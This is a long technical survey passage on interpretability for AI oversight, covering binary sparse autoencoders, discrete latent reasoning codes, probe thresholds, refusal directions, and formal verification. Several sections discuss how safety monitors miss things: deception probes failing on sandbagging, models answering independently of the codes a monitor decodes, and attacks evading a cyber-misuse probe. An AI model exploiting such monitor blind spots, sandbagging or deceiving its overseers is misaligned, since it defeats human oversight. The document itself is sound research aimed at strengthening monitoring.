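Later researchers tried removing strengths from the sparse autoencoder used to interpret a network, without changing the network itself. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) set the strength of every active atom to 1, so each reconstruction is the sum of the active atoms plus the usual offset.

Their reason was that many atoms have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. One atom in an ordinary dictionary for the small model SmolLM2-135M responded to documentation in Python code over most of its range, but its weakest activations came from all sorts of text. Someone looking only at the strongest examples would miss this. If every active atom has the same strength, there are no weak activations that could carry unrelated information unnoticed.

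Quirke and colleagues scored each atom by having a language model describe it from example passages, then judge from that description whether the atom was active on a highlighted token. The published comparison used *skip-transcoders*, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a feedforward part's output from its input. On average, the on-off atoms scored at least as well as the ordinary ones at every layer and every limit on the number of active atoms. One on-off atom, for the word "search" used as a verb or in similar ways, got a perfect score. However, the binary skip-transcoders had a larger reconstruction error, and SmolLM2 predicted text less accurately when it ran on their reconstructions.

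When Quirke and colleagues weighted the interpretability scores by how often each atom was active, the on-off atoms lost their advantage and the ordinary atoms scored slightly better. Some on-off atoms were active very often, the most frequent on over half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No ordinary atom was active on more than 10% of tokens.

A few frequent atoms can make this much difference because the weighted average counts each atom in proportion to how often it is active. Suppose 99 atoms are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8, and one atom is active on 50% of tokens and scores 0.2. The plain average is 0.79, but the weighted average is 0.30. Most atoms in this dictionary are readable, but an active atom picked at random from real activations will usually be the unreadable one. The weighted score is more relevant for monitoring, because a monitor sees the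 atoms that are active.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that when atoms could only be on or off, the information in weak strengths moved into the frequent atoms. For example, two atoms can capture the temperature arc only because their strengths vary. Two on-off atoms have only four combinations, so the autoencoder has to use more atoms or accept a larger error. The binary versions seem to have done some of both.

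The frequent atoms might simply be there because an autoencoder whose atoms all have a fixed length needs a few common ones to get the overall size of its output right. Researchers could test this by checking whether the on-off pattern of the frequent atoms predicts the activation strengths in an ordinary dictionary for the same layer. If it does, the strengths carried information that the binary version had to keep; otherwise, the frequent atoms probably serve another purpose.

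At three of the four layers tested, simple classifiers detected concepts more accurately when they used a few on-off atoms than when they used a few ordinary ones. An on-off atom may be a good detector for a concept with two values, even if the dictionary as a whole is no easier to read.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Researchers have also used codebooks to shorten a model's reasoning. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This is slow because the model produces the text one token at a time. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Latent Space* that most of those tokens are there to make the text coherent. In *latent reasoning*, the model produces a short series of vectors, or *latents*, instead of written steps. Coconut, an early system, feeds the last layer's activation back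 in as the next input without turning it into a word.

An overseer loses a lot when this happens, since text is already a finite code that people can read. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of that readability with a system called Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR). They turned about a million written solutions into images and ran them through an encoder designed to compress pages of text. They then used vector quantization, with both remedies for unused codes described earlier, to replace the encoder's output with codes from a list of 10,000. They added these codes to the language model's vocabulary so the model could generate them like ordinary tokens before answering. A separate decoder translates the codes back into text.

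They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on grade-school math problems.

| Method | Average length of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | None | 26.2% |
| Written steps | 127 tokens | 81.2% |
| Render-of-Thought, a continuous method | 32 vectors | 37.8% |
| DLR, trained on example solutions | 6.3 codes | 48.0% |
| DLR, with reinforcement learning added | 6.5 codes | 63.3% |

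Six codes from a list of 10,000 carry only about 80 bits, so DLR's accuracy is impressive for such a short sequence, though well below that of written steps. Accuracy improved as Chang and colleagues increased the codebook from 2,500 to 10,000 codes, then leveled off between 10,000 and 40,000. They attribute the plateau to codes that the model rarely used.

The decoded text often gives the right arithmetic with the wrong details, such as "Ethan" for "Eliza" or miles for meters. Chang and colleagues call these errors inconsequential, but in one example the decoded steps don't support the model's answer. The problem asks how many years it will take to make money on a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and yields 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The decoded steps multiply 90 by $1.50 to get $135 and then multiply that by 12, yet the model correctly answers one year. Either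 the decoder mistranslated the codes or the model got its answer some other way.

Some systems with a codebook don't pass discrete codes to later layers. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, trained a model called ConceptLM to predict the next token and also a "concept" for each group of four tokens. Each concept is a vector that summarizes the four tokens and need not match any concept a person would name. ConceptLM splits this vector into segments and gives each segment its own list of 64 codes. With twelve segments, 768 codes would allow about 5 × 10²¹ combinations.

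When ConceptLM predicts the next summary, it passes on a weighted mixture of all 64 codes for each segment. The weights can vary continuously, so the later layers receive a graded signal even though the list of codes is finite. An overseer who recorded only the highest-weighted code in each segment would lose the information in the weights. The method improved prediction, and a ConceptLM matched the largest GPT-2 model in the comparison using 76% of the training text or 63% of the parameters.

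### Whether the model uses its codes

The lemon tree example leaves open whether the answer depends on the codes at all. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested this by changing the latents but not the question. They used the released version of Render-of-Thought, their own reproduction of DLR without reinforcement learning, and their own continuous system, CALR. For each of 300 math problems, they deleted the latents or replaced them with latents from another problem, one fixed set, or random vectors of the same length. In a separate test, they kept the latents and removed the question before the model answered.

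| Condition | Render-of-Thought (continuous) | DLR (discrete) | CALR (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43% | 53% | 64.3% |
| Latents from another problem | 42% | 53% | 1.4% |
| Same latents for every problem | 43% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Random latents | 1% | 52% | 1.7% |
| Latents deleted | 1% | 51% | 0.8% |
| Question removed | 2% | 1% | 61.9% |

DLR's accuracy stayed near 53% no matter what was done to its codes, including deleting them. The codes did contain relevant information. A decoder recovered 53% of the arithmetic steps for the current problem from them, compared with 13% when Wei and colleagues checked the decoded text against a different problem. But the model didn't need that information to answer. Without the codes, it still did about twice as well as the model Chang and colleagues had trained to answer directly, so learning to produce the codes may have taught it something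 that it could use without them.

Render-of-Thought failed in a different way. Deleting its latents or replacing them with random vectors cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but latents from a different problem worked almost as well as its own. Decoding the latents recovered only 1% of the arithmetic steps. They seem to act as a signal to start answering and to carry no information about the problem. An overseer who tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that the model was reasoning with its latents, so this kind of test should also swap in latents from another problem.

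A readable code helps an overseer only if the model uses the code's content. Suppose a monitor decodes DLR's codes to look for signs of a harmful plan. If the model doesn't use what the codes contain, it could produce a harmful answer after harmless codes, even if the monitor decodes them accurately, and editing the codes would not change the answer.

The results cover only one version of DLR. Chang and colleagues' best version was trained with reinforcement learning, which might have taught it to rely on its codes. When they forced that version to stop after four codes, its average accuracy over four sets of problems fell by 12.4 points. This could mean that the later codes mattered, or that the interruption disrupted the model, as deletion seems to have disrupted Render-of-Thought. Swapping codes between problems would help distinguish these explanations. The reinforcement learning also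 rewarded codes whose decoded text led a second model to the right answer, but the second model could see the question too, so the reward didn't guarantee that the text was useful.

Wei and colleagues blame how both systems are trained, not whether their latents are continuous or discrete. Each system learns to produce latents that match a worked solution and to give the right answer when it can see both the question and the latents. It can do both well without relying on the latents for its answer. For CALR, they first trained a separate reader to work out answers from latents alone, then froze it. They then trained the main model to produce latents from which this reader could recover both the answer and the solution steps. Because the reader never saw the question, it could get information about the problem only through the latents.

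CALR did this without a codebook. Its accuracy fell to 1.4% when it was given another problem's latents, even with the right question still in its input, while removing the question lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. Decoding its latents recovered 74% of the current problem's arithmetic steps and 7% of another problem's. The comparison with DLR favors CALR somewhat, because CALR was trained with the same decoder used in the test. On the full set of problems, CALR scored 63.8%, about the same as DLR with reinforcement learning, but it used 32 vectors compared with DLR's six or seven codes.

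Wei and colleagues also tested whether CALR's later latents build on its earlier ones by replacing a block of latents from one problem with a block from another. Suppose the first problem goes 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 2 = 10, and the second goes 4 × 5 = 20, then 20 ÷ 2 = 10. If the first problem's reasoning continues from the second's intermediate result, it should give 20 − 2 = 18, which is the answer to neither problem. When they replaced the block while the model was still generating, the reader gave the predicted answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. The rate was 0.8% when they replaced the block only after the model had finished. The intermediate result therefore affected the answer by changing the later latents.

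Codebooks inside the layers leave fewer ways for information to bypass the codes. If every attention head has a codebook, all the information a token's activation receives from earlier text has to pass through codes. The feedforward parts can still add continuous vectors unless they have codebooks too. Adding single-code codebooks there made Tamkin and colleagues' finite-state-machine model perform much worse.

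## Reading concepts from activations

Ordinary language models have no codebooks, so an overseer has to read their concepts from activations that can vary continuously. A probe or a sparse autoencoder atom turns an activation into a number, and the overseer decides which numbers should raise an alarm. How to decide depends on whether the concept's effect on the model is discrete or graded.

### Where to set the threshold

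If a concept is discrete in its effect, the threshold can match a boundary the model itself uses. For example, Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct, so an overseer could put the threshold at the barrier between them. A small error in placing the threshold would matter little if few activations lie near the barrier.

The model's boundary may still be the wrong one for oversight. A threshold at the refusal boundary flags requests the model would refuse anyway and misses harmful requests that fall in the compliance basin, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

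If a concept is graded, the model supplies no boundary, and the overseer has to choose a threshold by weighing misses against false alarms. Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful, a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. Flagging the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

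The overseer should flag everything with a probability above 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and above 50% if the two are equally bad.

This rule needs *calibrated* scores, meaning that about 20% of requests with a score of 0.2 are harmful. Calibration depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so under 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

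A probe trained on yes-or-no labels estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. A score of 0.6 could come from a mildly harmful request, or from an ambiguous one that is either innocent or very dangerous. The threshold should be lower for the second request because *M* is larger. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to train a separate probe on examples labeled by severity.

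### Reading weekdays along one direction

Some concepts need more than one reading, whatever the threshold. For example, if the seven days of the week lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, a day *n* steps from Wednesday has a reading of cos(2π*n*/7) along the Wednesday direction, so Tuesday and Thursday have the same reading.

| Day | Along the Wednesday direction | Along the direction at right angles |
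|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Monday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.78 |
| Wednesday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Friday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.90 | 0.43 |

A threshold of 0.8 on the Wednesday direction detects Wednesdays perfectly. Tuesday and Thursday both have a value of 0.62 on that direction, so distinguishing them requires a second direction.

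Turning the single direction 10 degrees toward Thursday would give each day a different reading, with Wednesday at 0.98, Thursday at 0.75 and Tuesday at 0.48. This works only if every day has the same strength, but Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty about the day mostly changes the strength. A Wednesday at 76% of full strength would read 0.75, the same as a full-strength Thursday. Using two directions separates the day, given by the angle, from the strength, given by the distance from the center.

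Even two directions aren't enough if the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the readings. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a text mentions any weekday, and texts that mention none lie at the center of the circle. Along every direction in the plane, some days have readings above zero and others below, so no single threshold separates all seven days from the center. The sum of the two squared readings does separate them, because it is 1 for every day and 0 at the center. A real model might also have a separate direction for weekdays in general, which a linear probe could use.

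### When an atom covers only part of a concept

An atom that covers one stretch of a curve works like the Wednesday detector. Bassi and Tomar found such atoms for the depth of nested brackets in Gemma-2-2B. One responded only to text outside all brackets, one rose steadily with depth, and others peaked at particular depths. A monitor that tracked only an atom peaking at depth 3 could miss text at depth 8, because the atom's inactivity would show only that the depth was not close to 3. The atom that rises steadily would make a better alarm for deep nesting.

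Trained probes can have the same limitation. *The Shape of Beliefs* describes linear probes for a model's belief about the average of a distribution, with one probe for each value from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Each probe worked for averages near its own value and got worse for those farther away. If a model represented harmfulness along a similar curve, a probe or atom that responded to mildly harmful requests might not respond to the most dangerous ones. An overseer would need to find the whole group of atoms for the concept and test it across the full range.

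### One refusal direction or several

Refusal is the concept for which researchers have most closely studied how many directions are involved. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction, computed as a difference between average activations, determines whether a model refuses. If they are right, measuring activations along that direction is enough to monitor refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization instead of subtracting averages to search for directions along which a larger push makes refusal steadily more likely. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found *cones* of up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture of its basis directions with no negative weights. Directions throughout these cones affected refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions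 grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found several independent directions, meaning that intervening on one barely changed the readings along the others at any layer. Two directions could be perpendicular without being independent, because later layers could still link them.

A monitor that reads only one basis direction of a cone could miss part of what drives refusal. It would not detect a shift in the activation along another basis direction, and it would register only 1/√5, or about 45%, of a shift along an even mixture of five. But a cone describes which changes to activations alter the model's behavior, and natural refusals may occupy only a small part of it. Wollschläger and colleagues have some evidence that ordinary input can move activations along directions other than the original one, since changing a prompt's wording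 altered the reading along one of the independent directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories, from hate speech to questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly orthogonal. Yet steering along any of the 11 produced nearly the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for the missing details. Sparse autoencoder features were similarly split between a core shared across categories and others specific to a few.

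These results suggest that the decision to refuse acts almost like a single quantity, but reading the reason for it requires several directions. When two categories' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a shift along one gives only half its strength along the other, so a threshold tuned on hate speech could miss a refusal to give medical advice. The shared atoms are a better basis for a yes-or-no monitor, and the specific ones could help identify the reason. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type, so some of the differences may be noise, although Joad and colleagues checked for stability on separate prompts where they had enough of them.

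### Comparing linear probes with more flexible ones

A probe that can multiply readings together should do better than a linear one if safety concepts have shapes like the weekday circle. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested this on prompts labeled harmful or harmless, many of them written to evade detection. Their polynomial probe starts with an ordinary linear score and adds terms for products of two to five entries of the activation:

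score = *b* + Σ *wᵢzᵢ* + Σ *wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ* + …

Here *z* is the average activation over the prompt. The pairwise terms include the squares needed to answer the "any weekday" question. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
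| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe gained at most 1.4 points overall, but for particular categories of harm it improved accuracy by up to 10% in some models. Oldfield and colleagues also used graded scores to save computation. Their monitor stops after the linear terms if the score is clearly high or low, and computes the rest only for ambiguous prompts. This performed about as well as always using the full polynomial, with little more computation than a linear probe.

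*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) tested the effect of curvature more directly by simulating two groups of points on a sphere, with noise that moved points off its surface. Even a classifier that was given the exact sphere and measured distances along its surface achieved an AUC of only 0.934, compared with 0.933 for a linear probe, because the noise had destroyed the information that curvature might have provided.

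They then trained probes to tell which of two demographic groups a text referred to, such as men or women, using activations from six real models. In 72 tests with 300 texts each, a small neural network probe typically scored 0.015 below the linear probe and beat it by more than 0.005 only four times. With so few examples, the neural network lost more to overfitting than it gained from its flexibility.

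Both studies are good evidence for using linear probes on yes-or-no questions. Neither tested the harder task of reading a position along a curve, such as the one that represents the weekdays.

Hai and Li also show that a probe can score low because of the test rather than the probe itself. When every text contained a word that identified the group, linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of texts contained such a word and the rest had random labels, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, but no probe could have averaged more than about 0.755 on that mixture.

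### Deception probes on unfamiliar inputs

Deception probes have failed badly on some kinds of deception they weren't trained on, and curvature has little to do with it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on deceptive role-play by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

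Linear probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was available in linear form and the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars recovered most of the loss by using labeled examples from each new dataset to choose 8 to 15 principal components, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play. They also had a language model pick components whose descriptions sounded general, without using the new data. This raised one score from 0.706 to 0.881 but the other only from 0.606 to 0.662. They tested only linear probes, so a nonlinear one might have transferred better or worse.

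A probe can learn a direction whose ranking reverses on new inputs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes trained only on cases where the model complied had an AUROC near zero at the final layer when the model was deceptive, meaning their ranking was almost perfectly backward. In the training cases, the true answer was also the answer the model gave, so a probe could track either one, but the two differ when the model is deceptive. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases reached an AUROC of 1.000.

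Better training data may not help if the model lacks the internal state the probe is meant to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that lies about its goals with a "fanatic" that treats its harmful behavior as right. Probes detected the liar 96% to 100% of the time but missed the fanatic. Even a probe that can fit more complex shapes can't detect deception in a model that isn't deceiving anyone. An overseer would need a separate way to detect the harmful goal.

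### From scores to alarms

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, but a monitor has to act at a particular threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a planted instruction it had just read in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at a threshold chosen beforehand to allow false alarms on 5% of safe cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and treats the test as too small for firm conclusions.

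AUROC can be high even when no harmful cases are detected, if a few harmless cases have the highest scores. Suppose 8 out of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92 score below. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags five or fewer harmless cases misses every harmful case.

A threshold can also produce a different false-alarm rate on new data than on the data used to set it. In Gao's test, two other monitors with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of the same problem when developers set a threshold on curated harmless prompts and then apply it to real users. Updating the model can also change the false-alarm rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a probe that still ranked prompts correctly after an update, but whose old threshold no longer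 gave the intended rate.

A long task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of ten independent steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one. Gao therefore recommends setting thresholds on whole tasks. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate per task is within a 5% limit, an overseer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

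Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their thresholds this way for a probe on Beam, a model from Reflection AI, allowing alarms on at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. They trained the probe on about a million labeled passages from conversations in which AI agents used tools. The probe scores every token from 0 to 1 and uses a small recurrent network to take earlier tokens into account.

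At these thresholds, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. A general-purpose language model that read the text caught 72.7% at its own 5% setting. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. On stand-alone questions about security, it flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones but caught only 78.7% of the harmful ones. The false-alarm rate thus varied tenfold with the kind of traffic at the same thresholds. Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with other nonlinear designs but not with a purely linear one, so the results don't show whether nonlinearity helped.

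### Good averages and missed cases

In the comparisons, linear probes perform well on average on yes-or-no questions, so one could reasonably argue that a concept's geometry hardly matters for that measure. Choosing better training data would probably improve deception probes more than fitting curves would. But average performance doesn't show which cases a probe misses.

Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had gotten Beam to help with harmful tasks. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors, at least one successful attack still went unflagged, which is enough for an attacker who can try many times.

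The test also leaves out many of the cases where a graded concept is hardest to read. A language model labeled the passages by working through a series of policy questions. If its uncertainty about the answers could change the verdict, the passage stayed unlabeled and was excluded from training and testing. The 93.1% detection rate therefore applies only to passages with a clear label. The rate could be much lower for borderline passages, where the correct label is itself unclear.

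If a concept is represented along a curve, a linear probe could miss the most extreme cases while catching nearly all the others. Suppose harm ran along an arc of a circle, from harmless at 0° to most severe at 240°. A probe trained to separate harmless requests from moderately harmful ones at 90° would point toward 135°. If its threshold were halfway between the two groups, it would flag everything between 45° and 225°. If 2% of harmful requests lay beyond 225° and the rest lay within the flagged range, the probe would catch 98% of harmful requests but miss the most severe 2%. There is no evidence that harm has this shape, but a 98% overall catch rate wouldn't rule it out.

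Researchers could report detection rates separately for each kind and degree of harm. To measure how much the shape of the probe matters, they could compare a single-direction probe, a multi-direction probe and a polynomial probe on a quantity whose curve is already known, such as the number of characters in a line. They could then repeat the comparison on requests graded by severity. None of the studies of deception or harmful requests described here tested whether its concept lies on a curve.

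## Verifying claims about what a model represents

A monitor's detection rate describes only the requests in a test set, whereas verifying a claim means establishing it for every case it covers. Discrete concepts seem to make verification possible. An overseer could check every state of a model if there were few enough of them, each meant one thing, and the model used nothing else.

Having finitely many states is worth little by itself, since rounding already makes the number of possible activations finite but astronomical.

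A state may also not correspond to a single concept. Zhang and colleagues show that one concept can match several atoms, and one atom can match several concepts. Three atoms might be active on every picture of a tiger, and one of them also on every picture of a car. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a common type of sparse autoencoder, some concepts match no group of atoms. Suppose the activations for temperature lie on a straight line, and each atom is active on one side of some point. An atom active above 10 °C and another active below 20 °C are both active only in mild weather. But no group of atoms that are all active together can pick out extreme weather, below 10 °C or above 20 °C, because atoms that are active at both extremes are also active in between. A model could still use that concept, and an overseer going through the groups would never find it.

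Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't meet the condition that the model uses nothing beyond the features they identify, because models predict text worse when they run on the autoencoders' reconstructions. Networks with built-in codebooks come closer to meeting it, but the tests of discrete latent reasoning found that a model may hardly use its codes.

### Too many combinations to check

The number of states is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 atoms, of which 32 are active at a time. The number of ways to choose the 32 is

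16,384! / (32! × 16,352!) ≈ 2³³⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁹

A computer that checked 10¹⁸ combinations per second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to check them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The count also ignores how strongly each atom is active. Ordinary text produces a tiny share of these combinations, but an overseer who wants a guarantee about every possible input has to show which combinations can't occur.

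The usual reply is to check the parts and how they combine, instead of checking every whole. There are only 16,384 single atoms, and about 134 million pairs and 733 billion groups of three.

Such a *compositional* check works only if the effect of a combination follows from the effects of its parts. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 unless its input exceeds 1, in which case it outputs the excess. The atoms for violence and weapons each add 0.6 to the input. Either atom alone gives an output of 0, so checking atoms one at a time would suggest that neither affects the neuron, but together they give an output of 0.2. Checking pairs would reveal this, but would miss a case where three atoms each add 0.4, because the input exceeds 1 only when all three are present.

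*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) works out what a compositional proof has to control, using a crosscoder that describes all the layers of a small story-writing model with one set of features. If the error after one layer is at most *ε*, the error after the next is at most

*K* × *ε* + *t*

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and *t* is the error the layer adds, including the error from treating features as if they didn't interact. If *K* were 2 at each of 32 layers, an initial error of 0.001 would give a bound of over 4 million, even if the actual error stayed tiny.

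In the small model, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the features' total contribution, on average. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for a single feedforward layer but useless for the whole model.

### Checking a continuous concept

Verification is still possible when representations are continuous, because one test can cover a whole neighborhood of activations. Suppose a monitor's score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance in activation space, and at some test point the score is 0.5 above the alarm threshold. Every activation within 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 of that point then has a score at or above the threshold. If every test point has this margin, the overseer only needs enough points that each activation being checked is within 0.1 of one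 of them.

| Where the activations lie | Spacing between test points | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of length 10 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 10 by 10 square | 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141 | 71² = 5,041 |
| Five-dimensional cube of side 10 | 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.089 | 112⁵ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |

The grid spacing shrinks in higher dimensions because the corners of each cell must be within 0.1 of its center. The number of points grows exponentially with dimension, as it does for codebooks. But the curve takes 50 checks, while the combinations of atoms take 10⁹⁹, so the number of things that can vary independently matters more here than whether they vary smoothly.

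The method has two demanding conditions, one of which is that the overseer knows the manifold. Real activations scatter around a curve. If they can be up to 0.06 away from it, each test point certifies only 0.04 of the curve in either direction, so the overseer needs 125 points instead of 50. If they can be more than 0.1 away, no number of test points on the curve is enough.

The other condition is a valid bound on the rate of change, not just the steepest change anyone has measured. For a linear probe, the exact bound is the length of its weight vector. For a claim about the model's output, the overseer has to bound every later layer and multiply the bounds. Discrete effects make verification harder. In the earlier refusal example, the curve's steepest slope is *k*/4, which is 0.5 for the gradual curve with *k* = 2 and 10 for the step-like one with *k* = 40. With a single bound for the whole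 curve, the step-like version needs 20 times as many test points for the same margin.

Formal verifiers can cover infinitely many inputs at once by computing with ranges instead of testing points one by one. For example, if *x* is between 1 and 2 and *y* is between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes max(0, *x* − 2*y*) must output a value between 0 and 2.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used such a verifier on sparse autoencoders and on transcoders, which imitate a layer's feedforward part. They took paraphrases of a sentence, formed a continuous region around the resulting activations, and calculated how far the reconstruction could be from the original anywhere in that region. For an autoencoder on layer 1 of GPT-2, no coordinate could be off by more than 1. This is a large error bound because paraphrasing changed the activations themselves by similar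 amounts. The bounds were looser in later layers. Retraining an autoencoder using the verifier during training tightened its bound at layer 6 by about 90%.

Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the region for only two or three of the 20 most active atoms. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. Each guarantee also covers only one layer. Chaining them requires each block's range of outputs to fit inside the region checked for the next block, and at layer 6 that region was about five times too small.

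### Extracting finite automata from networks

Some researchers look for a small number of states inside a trained network. A *finite automaton*, such as the finite-state machine in the codebook test, changes state according to each symbol it reads. Questions about it, such as whether it can ever accept a forbidden string, have exact answers. A *recurrent neural network* also reads one symbol at a time, but its state is a vector of real numbers.

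Many extraction methods assume that these vectors form clusters, one for each state. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), if the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different clusters, researchers commonly keep the more frequent transition. This discards evidence that the clusters are wrong.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used such conflicts to improve the partition. They began with all the vectors in a single region. A learning algorithm called L* tested which strings the network accepted and proposed an automaton. They compared this automaton with a second one based on the regions. Where the two disagreed about a string, running the network on it showed which was wrong. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they gave L* the string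 as a counterexample. If the partition was wrong, they split a region.

The extraction method was tested on networks trained to recognize languages that ten-state automata can define. Most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and they agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Extraction took at most 30 seconds. An older method, which splits the range of each hidden-state coordinate in half in advance, often produced over 60,000 states and hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

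The counterexamples may be more useful for oversight than the automata. One network recognized simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method quickly found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

Extraction doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network, because both automata could be wrong in the same way. For the email network, Weiss and colleagues never obtained an accurate automaton. Some concepts also have no complete finite description. Recognizing balanced parentheses at any depth requires counting without limit, so each automaton was right only up to some depth. Each counterexample typically added one more level.

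Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the method to one-layer transformers. For six simple languages, they recovered exactly the intended machine in 17 of 18 runs. In one language, the task was to track a position in a row of three squares. The transformer was right 95% of the time near the end of long strings, but the extracted machine was always right, so it described the task better than it described the transformer. A safety proof about such a machine would not cover the transformer's errors. The method failed on parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), which the transformer hadn't learned for strings longer than those in training.

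*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) reports that continuing to train a network after it had perfectly learned a language reduced the number of examples needed to extract an accurate automaton from it. This may be because further training draws vectors for the same state closer together.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a finite model of the sequences a network can generate, leaves out unlikely branches, and proves a limit on the resulting error. The method works whether the activations are discrete or continuous, because the outputs are discrete tokens.

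### Compact proofs

Other researchers start with an explanation of how a network works and try to turn it into a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models mostly do this by attending far more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to.

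Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A good explanation of how the model works should allow a shorter proof of its accuracy. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. This result and some further shortcuts cut the work to about 2²⁵ operations, and the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. Proofs that used more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2%.

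The guarantees weaken because the proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. For example, attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. A simple approximation of the product has a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

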